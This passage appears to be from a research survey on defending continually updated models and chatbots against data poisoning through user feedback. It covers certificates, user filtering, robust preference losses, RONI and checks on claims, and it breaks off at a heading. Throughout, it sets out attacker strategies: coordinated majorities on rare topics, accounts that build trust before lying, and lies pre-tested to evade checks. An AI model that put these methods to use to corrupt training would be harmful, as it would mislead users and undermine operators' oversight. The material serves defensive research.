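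Bose and colleagues tested a defence on a 20-dimensional version, adding random noise to each update and using the certificate to choose the noise's shape. They report much lower error with the defence than without it. This is hard to explain, because the noise adds error and, since it averages to zero, can't cancel the shift the attackers cause. Under the paper's formula, the certificate also rises with the amount of noise, which implies that adding no noise would be best.

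Regularization defends linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. Each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ση, where σ is the strength of the regularization, and adds a vector of length at most η. The average length of the attackers' accumulated additions therefore never exceeds ε/σ. With 1% attackers (ε = 0.01) and σ = 0.01, that limit is 1. Stronger regularization lowers the limit but makes honest data harder to fit. Attackers can also change which honest examples trigger an update, and the full certificate accounts for this.

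The team tested the certificates on three sets of images, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. A ready-made network reduced each image to a short list of numbers, and the classifier learned to tell two kinds of image apart. All three types of attack did less harm than the certified limit, as they must if the certificates are correct. The most harm any attack could do lies somewhere between the most harm these attacks did and the certified limit.

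The experiment closest to a chatbot trained a linear reward model on HelpSteer, an open dataset of chatbot answers scored from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The team used BERT, a small language model, to turn each prompt and answer into features, then reduced these to 30 dimensions and added a constant. They trained the reward model to predict the scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Some choices of step size and regularization left the reward model much more vulnerable than others, according to both the certificates and the simulated attacks. The paper plots these results for helpfulness and correctness but gives no values, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

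This reward model is much simpler than a deployed language model. It has 31 weights, and its BERT features stay fixed, whereas training a language model changes the features. To compute the certificate, the operator must also search over a square matrix with one row for each weight. For an added module with ten million weights, that matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

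The certificate also limits only the average harm over time, so attackers could do more harm than that on a chosen day. An operator could in principle measure the harm from a narrow attack by defining harm as the error on a single topic, but the image experiments measured error on the same kind of data that honest users supplied.

### Recent work on models that keep updating

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that when reinforcement learning collects human preferences during training, an attacker can make the model settle on an inferior policy of the attacker's choice with little tampering. They proposed a training method that withstands any attacker whose total tampering stays within a fixed limit, and tested both the attack and the defense in simulations. The attacker they studied flips preference labels, but chatbot users can also create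 new comparisons by writing prompts.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tested language models that update an added module during a conversation. The attacker sent eleven preparatory queries before the main harmful request, and the model trained on each one after answering it. Attacks succeeded more often against the updating model than against a frozen copy. When the researchers kept the conversation the same but trained the model on other text, such as queries about a different harmful behaviour, the training added little to the attacks' success rate. The attacks' success therefore depended on what the model trained on as well as on what it read.

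The model could also skip updates that fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 changed the success rate by at most four percentage points. In one set of tests, the higher threshold skipped no more than 2% of queries, evidently because the others looked ordinary enough to pass. These tests show that a sequence of small updates can weaken a language model's safeguards, but they involve one person's conversation, with no honest users to push back.

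Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a model that learns from a sequence of datasets and limits how far each one can move it. They prove that no such method can guarantee convergence to the right answer if attackers poison a constant share of the datasets and shift their average. In the one-dimensional example above, for instance, a steady 1% of attackers keeps θ away from 0 forever.

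Rare attacks are easier to handle, even very large ones, but the operator has to tell an attack from a repair. If one update moves the model a long way, the new data may be poisoned, or honest data may be correcting a model that earlier attacks had damaged. Hu and Duan resolve this by comparing consecutive updates. In one dimension, suppose each update u_t moves the model a fraction s of the way to w_t, the value that best fits the new dataset. Then

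$$u_t-(1-s)\,u_{t-1}=s\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Combining two successive updates can cancel out the model's earlier position. Suppose attacks have moved a model to 5, and two honest datasets then both point to 0. With s = 0.5, each update moves the model halfway to its dataset's target, so the updates are −2.5 and −1.25. The first looks suspicious by itself, but subtracting half of it from the second gives zero, which shows that the two datasets agree. Hu and Duan's guarantee covers a fixed number of poisoned datasets, however long the model runs, but not a steady stream of them.

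### Limits per update and over a lifetime

If the operator applies a bounded-influence rule separately at each update, the permitted shifts add up. With a limit of L per user per update, F attackers can move the model by up to F·L·T over T updates. A model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes does, goes through about 1,750 updates a year. A user who can shift the log-odds of an answer by only 0.001 each time could shift them by 1.75 in a year, enough to raise a false answer's probability from 50% to 85%.

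Honest users may prevent this by submitting opposing corrections, as in the one-dimensional example. On a topic that nobody else corrects, only a limit built in by the operator would prevent it.

One option is a lifetime budget for each account. The operator records how much each user has moved the model and ignores further corrections once the total reaches a set amount Λ. F accounts can then move the model by at most F·Λ, however many updates follow. But a user with hundreds of valid corrections will use up the budget, while an attacker can open another account for a few cents.

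Alternatively, the operator can keep the original model and every correction, and recompute the result from the full history at each update. All of a user's corrections count as one input, so the limit stays at L instead of growing with T. This requires far more computation than updating the latest version, and the operator must store users' data indefinitely.

A method that takes less compute is to move the model a small fraction of the way back to the original at every update. If that fraction is 1%, a user who adds L each time can never move the model by more than 100L. But honest corrections fade too. Unless users keep repeating them, they lose half their effect in 69 updates, which is about two weeks if the model updates every five hours.

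None of these limits covers indirect influence. If some other users approve a false answer, their approval counts against their own budgets, not the attackers'.

### Delay, account age and rollback

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate how many honest requests the updated detector would reject. For a chatbot, a delay would also give the operator time to notice that many accounts had submitted similar corrections, and it would slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. If the model updates every five hours, an attacker can test about 1,750 batches a year and see the result of each before sending the next. If each result takes a week to appear, the attacker can test only about 50. Honest corrections would also be delayed by a week, which matters most when they concern news or security flaws.

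An operator can also limit the combined weight of new accounts. If accounts less than a month old can supply at most 10% of the weight on any topic, and all older accounts are honest, the formula for θ* gives a limit of 0.11c, even if thousands of new accounts join in. A single cap across all topics would leave rare topics exposed. Attackers can respond by opening accounts early and waiting, or by using stolen ones.

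After detecting an attack, the operator can undo it by restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of the model) from before the attack began and retraining on the later corrections, leaving out the attackers'. This requires a complete log of corrections and a good idea of when the attack started.

Snapshots also help detect slow drift. If each update moves an answer by 0.001 and the alarm goes off at 0.01, comparing each version with the previous one will never trigger the alarm. Comparing the current version with a snapshot from 1,000 updates ago will show a shift of 1. But legitimate changes build up in the same way, so someone still has to decide which changes to keep.

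### Certificates that count months

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting an attack's length instead of its size. They point out that one person can pose as many users but can't go back in time to submit data. They define an attack's earliness as how long ago it began and its duration as the time from its first poisoned example to its last.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the latest k models on every answer. Suppose 24 monthly models all give the right answer. An attack that began 11 months ago can have corrupted at most 11 of them, and the other 13 still outvote those. This holds even if attackers submitted a million false corrections in each of those months. If the vote was 18 to 6 before the attack, the guarantee may cover only five months.

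Each model can also train on several months of data. That helps when data are scarce, but one month of poisoned data then affects several models. If each model uses n months, an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on a classifier that sorted 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of the answers were provably safe from attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly from the baseline of 54%.

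Wang and Feizi's certificate allows for any poisoned data within the time limit, so watching the model gives attackers no advantage unless their attack also changes what honest users submit. Bose and colleagues nonetheless describe Wang and Feizi's attacker as poisoning the data in a single step, without reacting to the model.

Voting is harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes free text instead of choosing from 41 labels. Running 24 full language models would also take a lot of computation, although Wang and Feizi note that the models can share most of their layers, as theirs did. Voting also delays true changes as much as false ones. When a fact changes, the older models keep voting for the old answer, and with 24 monthly models the new answer needs 13 months to win a majority.

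## Experiments that filter by user and by example

An operator can try to find false corrections and discard them before training, instead of limiting how much each correction counts. Meta ran what appears to be the fullest direct test of this approach on feedback from chatbot users. The test dates from 2022, used a small classifier, and assumed a far larger share of attackers than a popular chatbot is likely to face. But it compared several filters against several kinds of dishonest user, and included a case where filtering made things worse.

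### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. Meta wanted to train later versions on what people wrote and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this training would happen in large batches, not after every conversation.

Paid workers who read a sample of the conversations judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. People who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. If bad input comes from repeat offenders, filtering based on everything a user has submitted should work better than filtering each message alone.

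The ratings were also unreliable. Paid workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The team recorded a dislike if any one of three workers disliked the answer, which lowers measured agreement with likes and raises it for dislikes, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

To measure how well filters work, researchers need to know which labels are false. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore simulated the users in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, trains a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each simulated user submits about ten messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. The training set has only 200 messages, from about 20 users, half of whom are trolls. Another 24 messages help decide when to stop training and which filter settings to use.

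There are six types of troll:

- Standard trolls submit ordinary messages and reverse 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls also reverse 80% of the labels, but submit text that people wrote to fool a classifier, such as abuse without swear words.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
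- Gaslight trolls submit only disguised unsafe text and mark all of it as safe.

These users write the text as well as the label, so they have more control than users who can only rate a chatbot's answers. They are more like users who submit edits or state facts.

### How the filters work

Every filter starts with cross-validation, which produces a second opinion on each label:

1. Divide the training messages into several groups.
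2. Set one group aside, train a reference model on the others, and use it to predict the labels of the messages in the group set aside.
3. Repeat this for each group, so that every message has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

Single-example filtering removes a message or flips its label when the user's label conflicts with the prediction. Whole-user removal discards everything a user submitted if the share of their labels that conflict with the predictions exceeds a threshold. Combined filtering removes those users first, then removes the remaining messages whose labels conflict.

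The fourth method, Soft PURR, gives each message x a score:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g\big(U(x)\setminus x\big),\qquad f(x)=y\,p+(1-y)(1-p)$$

Here y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the reference model's probability that the message is unsafe, so f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label. The function g averages f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the relative weight of f and g. The filter removes messages with low scores. For example, if f is 0.4 and α is 0.5, the message scores 0.65 when the user's other messages average 0.9, and 0.3 when they average 0.2.

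A small calculation shows why it helps to group messages by user. Let a be the reference model's accuracy. An honest user's labels conflict with its predictions a fraction 1 − a of the time. A standard troll's labels conflict a fraction

$$0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.2+0.6a$$

of the time. If a is 70%, these rates are 30% and 62%. A single-example filter would then remove 70% of the false labels but also 30% of the true ones. With ten messages per user and a threshold of one half, whole-user removal would discard about 68% of trolls and only 5% of honest users, assuming that the reference model's errors are independent.

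The gap between the two rates is 1.6a − 0.8, which is zero when the reference model is right half the time. When it is right less often than that, honest users look worse than trolls.

### Error rates

The table gives the final classifier's error on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. Perfect removal uses the researchers' knowledge of who the trolls were. Soft bootstrapping, an older method, trains on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction, without removing anything.

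| Trolls | Ordinary training | Flip single labels | Remove single messages | Soft bootstrapping | Remove whole users | Combined filtering | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 23% | 19% | 24% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe | 21% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
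| Unsafe | 22% | 17% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 11% | 8% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 29% | 31% | 21% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, combined filtering cut the error from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal. When everyone was honest, it raised the error slightly, from 4% to 5%. It caught 83% of the standard trolls' messages, but 46% of the messages it removed were false alarms.

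Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best. The table supports this for combined filtering but not for whole-user removal, which never did better than removing single messages and did worse against four of the six troll types. The trolls labelled some of their messages correctly, and whole-user removal discards those too.

### When the reference model learns the poison

Against gaslight trolls, every filter that removed messages or flipped labels raised the classifier's error, from 21% with ordinary training to between 28% and 38%.

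The most likely cause is that the reference model learned from the same poisoned data. The trolls' overall share was one half, but almost all the disguised unsafe text in the training set came from them, and they marked it safe. After training on one batch of this text, the model would therefore predict "safe" for the next. That prediction would match the trolls' labels and conflict with the label of an honest user who marked a similar message unsafe.

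The detection figures for single-message removal fit this explanation. The filter caught only 12% of the gaslight messages, and only 29% of the messages it removed came from trolls. If trolls supplied 100 of the 200 messages, the filter removed 12 of theirs and about 29 honest ones, which raised the poisoned share of the data from 50% to 55%.

The paper reports that whole-user removal had the highest error of all, 38%, even though it removed 63% of the gaslight messages and no honest ones. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the 24 messages used to choose the settings also carried trolls' labels, so the team's procedure selected a classifier that too often labeled messages safe.

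### Tests on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried two of the filters on BlenderBot 3's public conversations. Three paid workers judged each of 527 human messages from 81 conversations, and the team measured how well the filters identified the poor ones. Soft PURR, which took the user's other messages into account, did better than the filter that judged each message alone. The test did not cover false ratings, and the team did not train a chatbot on the filtered data.

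In Meta's next paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did test the filtering of ratings. They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, then measured how often it correctly classified answers that three paid workers had unanimously judged good or bad.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
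|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings after whole-user removal | 82.0% |
| 22,928 paid workers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' ratings and filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering added 1.3 percentage points. Paid ratings did far better with a quarter as many labels, although the test was biased towards them because paid workers had also supplied the right answers. Nobody knows how many of the public ratings were malicious, so the gain may be small because the filter missed most of the bad ratings or because there were few to find.

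The same paper shows why discarding ratings from all abusive users would be a mistake. A classifier marked roughly 30% of conversations as adversarial. Even in those, paid workers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked, compared with 77% of the answers that users had not rated. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly, and a careful poisoner could avoid the filter by being polite.

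### Estimating each person's reliability

Cross-validation fails when trolls outnumber honest users and agree with one another. Ilagan (2023) replied to Ju and colleagues in *Learning to love diligent trolls* with a method that can learn from such trolls. Several users label each message, and a statistical model, latent class analysis, sorts the messages into two groups while estimating how each user tends to label each group. A troll who reverses nearly every label is then as informative as an honest user, because the operator can reverse the labels back.

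The labels alone can't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumed the larger group was, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. In simulations with 50 users and five labels per message, the method was highly accurate even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. It did badly when 90% of users were trolls who answered at random, and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

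This method requires different users to label the same messages, which rarely happens with a public chatbot. Each simulated user labelled about 20 messages that others had also labelled. The lack of overlap is also an obstacle for Mehestan. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also relies on several people judging the same pair of answers, and assumes that each pair has a true preference to recover.

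Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid the need for overlap by using the model in training as the second opinion. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the user's preference, and η the estimated fraction of that user's labels that are correct. The probability that this label is correct is then

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training pushes the model towards the label with weight w and towards the opposite label with weight 1 − w. The software then sets η to the average w of the user's labels and repeats the cycle. Adding this procedure to four standard training methods raised their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, by up to 7 percentage points. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates of η converge to the true values, but only if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, a condition that attackers aim to break.

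Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and let a person's trust become negative. They train simulated robots from experts who compare pairs of recorded movements. The probability that expert k prefers movement i to movement j is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i-R_j)\big)$$

where R is the reward that the system is learning and α_k is its trust in the expert. A positive α_k means that the system follows the expert, a value near zero that it ignores the expert, and a negative value that it reverses what the expert reports. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all these probabilities the same, so the data fit a world of honest experts and a world of liars equally well.

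The method chooses between the right reward and the reversed one by majority. It starts with equal trust in every expert and all rewards at zero, so the first training step follows the majority. It found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who always lied, but the reversed reward in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three liars. On a simulated task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one liar among four experts, the robot eventually succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that trusted everyone equally hardly ever did.

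Consistent liars are again more useful than people who answer at random. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and a liar, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons, compared with 263 when a third random expert replaced the liar. But when a liar told the truth half or three quarters of the time, the estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive. A poisoner who lies about one company and is honest about everything else would earn a good deal of trust. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that reversing someone's labels makes sense only when everybody shares one goal, since it could otherwise reverse an honest minority's views.

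*BayesJudge* (2026) tests an easier attack, in which one simulated rater gives the same answer to every question. The model learns that this rater's answers carry no information, and the other ratings are hardly affected. However, an attacker could avoid detection by varying the answers.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Other methods keep no record of who sent a label, and change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped at random. Its loss, rDPO, corrects for these flips on average. In tests with such noise, models trained with rDPO produced better answers than those trained with ordinary DPO or with an older adjustment called cDPO.

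The three losses differ in how hard each label pushes the model. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference, the push is proportional to:

| Loss | Size of the push | At p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.3 |
| rDPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.83 |

rDPO pushes the model harder than DPO does because random flips cancel part of the signal from honest labels, and rDPO scales up what remains. But when attackers supply most of the labels on a topic, the remaining signal is theirs, and rDPO strengthens it by two thirds in this example.

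Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as the length of the answers and how predictable the text is. In one test, they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset Hillel and colleagues used for ordinary ratings, and trained a model with a billion weights. The model picked the better answer 70.8% of the time with FA-DPO, 51.9% with DPO and 47.7% with rDPO. The flips followed a pattern, and rDPO, which does well when flips are random, scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

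That pattern suited FA-DPO because the researchers chose which labels to flip using measurable features of the text, and the method could learn the pattern from length alone. If attackers chose pairs by topic, the method could not learn the pattern from length unless topic affected length.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* instead uses a loss under which a label has almost no effect once it contradicts the model strongly enough. The loss needs no estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the paper proves that an earlier robust loss, Dr. DPO, lacks this property. But a new update starts with p at 0.5 for every pair, so at first no label contradicts the model. KTO has a similar property, which did not stop Hillel and colleagues' attack. A loss of this kind can also give almost no weight to an honest expert's correction when the model strongly favours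 the mistake.

None of these losses assumes an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Yang and colleagues assume one in their October 2026 paper on defence, and they do not try to identify the flipped labels. Their method, Trim-K, described earlier, removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, which are the pairs whose two answers differ most. K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The guarantees hold for any choice of K flips, but only for log-linear models and only if the operator has not set K too low.

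The paper tests the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which it describes as a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. It measures how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attack flipped the pairs with the most impact, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Trim-K removes those pairs, so its large improvement is unsurprising.

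Trim-K helped much less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. Adding it to training with a penalty for moving far from the reference model reduced the divergence from 0.1296 to 0.1176. With fewer flips, the information lost by discarding good pairs could outweigh the benefit.

### Attackers with a good record

None of these experiments includes a group that first behaves well and then attacks, but the formulas show roughly what would happen. Under whole-user removal with a threshold θ, an attacker who submits m false labels stays below the threshold by also submitting about

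$$m\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

true ones, assuming that the reference model predicts the truth. With a threshold of one half, that is one true label for each false one, and with a threshold of 20% it is four. Rating a few obviously good answers would be enough.

Under Cao and colleagues' formula, a label counts as more likely right than wrong whenever p, the probability the model gives the user's preference, is greater than 1 − η, where η is the user's estimated reliability. A user with an η of 95% therefore outweighs the model unless p is below 5%. In the version for large datasets, η is a running average, so it falls once the user starts submitting false labels. If each new batch of labels counts for 10% and p stays at 0.1, the weights on this user's first three false labels are 0.68, 0.57 and 0.47. Each such account can therefore submit about two false labels with weights above 0.5, so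 a group with a hundred established accounts could submit about 200.

Combined filtering is more robust because it still checks each label from a trusted user. Attackers gain nothing from building a good record when a method ignores identity. However, such methods must judge labels in other ways, usually by comparing them with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels, and a group of users who coordinate their labels can exploit that.

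In the earlier example, ten attackers and four honest users correct the same topic. The reference model trains on ten false corrections and three true ones when the filter sets aside an honest correction, and on nine false and four true when it sets aside a false one. Either way, a model that follows the majority predicts the false answer, so the filter removes all four honest corrections and keeps all ten false ones. This raises the attackers' local share from 71% to 100%. Cao and colleagues' method would also raise its estimates of the attackers' reliability, because the trained model's predictions would match their labels.

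| Defence | Attackers build a good record first | Attackers agree and outnumber honest users on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example filtering | No advantage | Fails |
| Whole-user removal | Fails | Fails |
| Combined filtering | Small advantage | Fails |
| Latent class analysis | Fails | Works only if they lie about most things |
| Reliability learned with the model | Fails at first | Fails |
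| rDPO and FA-DPO | No advantage | Fails |
| Trim-K | No advantage | Guarantee holds but is very weak |

Trim-K's guarantee covers both strategies because it allows for any K flips, no matter who sends them or how well they agree. But as an earlier section showed, the guarantee on a rare topic depends on K divided by the number of comparisons about that topic, so it is very weak once attackers supply most of those comparisons.

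An operator could keep a separate estimate of each user's reliability on each topic, so that someone who earned trust by rating recipes could not use it to praise a company's shares. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work. However, few people correct the same topic often enough to build a record. Someone guessing at random has a one in eight chance of getting three binary labels right, and most users would never submit even three on one obscure subject.

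## Experiments that check what a correction says

Most of the defences described so far depend on how many users agree, so ten attackers can defeat four honest users who correct the same topic. An operator can instead judge each correction by its content, or by how training on it changes the model. One correction with good evidence could then outweigh any number of false ones. Researchers have tried this with spam filters, small language models and the stored memories of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The checks stopped many crude attacks, but often failed to distinguish lies from true corrections of the model's mistakes.

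### Rejection on negative impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. In the paper's dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter starts treating ordinary words as signs of spam. About 100 such emails among 10,000 made the filter unusable.

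The team's defence, rejection on negative impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Average the result over five random draws, and discard the new email if it does too much harm.

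In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate test emails on average, while no ordinary spam email added more than 4.4 such errors.

RONI failed against focused attacks, which target one future message. A contractor might send spam full of a competitor's name and products so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. The test emails do not include the bid, so the filter's accuracy on them hardly changes.

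*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a variant called tRONI, which measures an example's effect on the attacker's target alone. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that tRONI requires the operator to already know the target. Attackers may evade both versions by using many examples that each do little harm.

### A stream of true and false claims

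Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested a series of checks on language models that learn from statements of fact. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a stream of short claims in batches of 16 and learned from them through a small added module.

The stream included 400 true facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which no model could have known already. Some lies gave other details about these people. Others contradicted real facts that the model knew, using false versions from CounterFact, a public dataset. In most runs, lies made up 30% of the new facts and lies combined. Later runs added 100 legitimate updates, in which a fact the model knew had changed in the experiment's imaginary world.

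Several recent training methods select the inputs that a model finds most surprising, in order to concentrate on what is new. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, surprise is

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\log\frac{1}{p_1}+\dots+\log\frac{1}{p_n}\Big)$$

where p₁ to p_n are the probabilities that the model with weights θ gives to the answer's tokens, each after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learned from a claim only if its surprise exceeded 1, which means that the model gave the answer's tokens a typical probability below e⁻¹, or 37%.

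A lie about a known fact always passes the surprise test, because the model expects the true answer. Models that selected claims by surprise alone absorbed 99 to 100% of these lies and 68 to 86% of the lies about invented people. A model trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts. Lies made up about a quarter of the training claims under both methods, because true new facts are also surprising.

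The lies also appeared in the model's free answers, unlike most of the facts that *LLM Hypnosis* tried to plant through ratings. With selection by surprise, the model stated 98% of the lies about known facts when the questions kept their original wording, but at most 37% when they were reworded. The attackers who planted these lies wrote the training text themselves, which gave them much more control than a thumbs-up does.

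### Conflict with the original model

The next check compares a claim with the answer that the model would have given before any user taught it anything. If θ₀ denotes the original weights and ŷ that model's own answer, the gap is

$$g(x,y)=s_{\theta_0}(x,y)-s_{\theta_0}(x,\hat y)$$

The check holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more. At a gap of 6, the original model gives its own answer about 400 times the per-token probability it gives the claim. Metales and Grabenheinrich first used the current model for this comparison, but in a pilot that version held back 46% of the true claims because the model became overconfident in patterns it had just learned. The original model is also frozen, so attackers cannot shift it.

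The researchers measured how well the gap separates lies from true claims by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When lies about known facts were compared with true new facts, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 across three models with up to three billion weights. For lies about invented people, it was 0.49 to 0.50, because the original model had no answer for those lies to contradict.

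The check barely distinguished lies about known facts from legitimate updates, with an AUC of 0.53. It held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. This was almost inevitable, because both came from CounterFact's false versions of facts, and the updates were true only under the experiment's rules. Real news might be easier to recognise. For example, a new prime minister is usually someone the model already associates with politics, though an attacker can also choose a plausible name.

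A simpler signal, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well. It is computed without the claim, yet it separated lies about known facts from new facts with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. The check therefore seems mostly to detect that a claim concerns something the model has already learned.

Attackers who can run the original model can also test their lies in advance. About 23% of the lies about known facts had a gap below 6, and an attacker could submit only those.

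### Outside judges

An operator can also use a second language model to judge whether each claim is true. When Metales and Grabenheinrich simulated judges that were right 60 to 90% of the time, the learning model absorbed nearly every lie the judge approved and few that it rejected. Adding the conflict check cut the number of absorbed lies about known facts to between a third and a fifth of what it had been.

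Real judges made different mistakes. The researchers told two of them, phi4 (14 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (three billion), that any source supplied with a claim was correct. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted and the share the conflict check held back across the three learning models.

| Claim | Held back by conflict check | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
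| Lie about a known fact | 71–81% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 29–34% | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with source | 27–33% | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 27–33% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update, with source | 67–84% | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update, no source | 67–84% | 4% | 1% |

Both judges rejected most legitimate updates even when given a correct source. A third judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved about two of 170 lies per run but rejected about half of the true claims. The true claims it rejected were almost exactly the ones without a source. All three are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none could look anything up, so a current model with web search would probably accept more true claims.

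A judge's verdict doesn't depend on how many people submit a claim, so attackers gain nothing directly from being the majority on a topic, though they can still make more attempts. If phi4's verdicts on different lies were independent, an attacker who submitted ten lies about known facts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one accepted. An attacker who wants one particular lie accepted could try different wordings.

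The judge and the conflict check also tend to miss the same lies. Phi4 accepted 5.9% of all lies about known facts, but 11.5% of those that the conflict check would have let through. The evidence is weak, because the two judges wrongly accepted only 28 distinct lies between them. If the pattern is real, an operator who multiplies the two error rates will underestimate how many lies get past both checks.

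### Why a test on unrelated facts misses a narrow lie

Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected their main protection to be a regression test, which checks whether an update has damaged the model's existing knowledge. After each batch, the software measured the model's preference for the true answer over a false one on up to 200 known facts. If that preference had fallen too far, the software restored the model's previous version.

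With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test rejected more than half of the roughly 70 batches in a run. The model learned 40% of the new facts, down from 67% without the test, and absorbed 20% of the lies, down from 31%. The test slowed all learning but barely reduced the share of lies among the claims the model trained on, from 15.3% to 14.7%, because each rejected batch contained true claims as well as false ones.

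The geometry of a small update shows why. Let v be the gradient of the lie's log-probability and w_i the gradient of the model's preference on test fact i. Training on the lie moves the weights by ηv, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the two quantities then change by

$$\text{lie: }\ \eta\lVert v\rVert^2\qquad\qquad\text{test fact: }\ \eta\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert\cos\varphi_i$$

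where φ_i is the angle between v and w_i. If the gradients are about equally long, the test fact moves cos φ_i times as far as the lie. For unrelated subjects this cosine should be close to zero, and it can have either sign, so the changes partly cancel out over many facts.

The test also has to allow for the drift that honest learning causes, so it treated an average loss of preference as a sign of harm only above about 0.55 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token. If a lie gains 10 nats and the cosine averages 0.01, the average loss is only 0.1, which is below that threshold.

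Adding the attacked fact to the test would not help much. If the loss on one fact in 200 rises by 10 nats, the average rises by only 0.05 nats. The operator could score that fact separately and see a large change, but an honest update would change the score just as much. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know the right answer. This is practical for a list of likely targets, such as election dates or drug doses, but not for every small company that an attacker might choose.

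### Trusted sources

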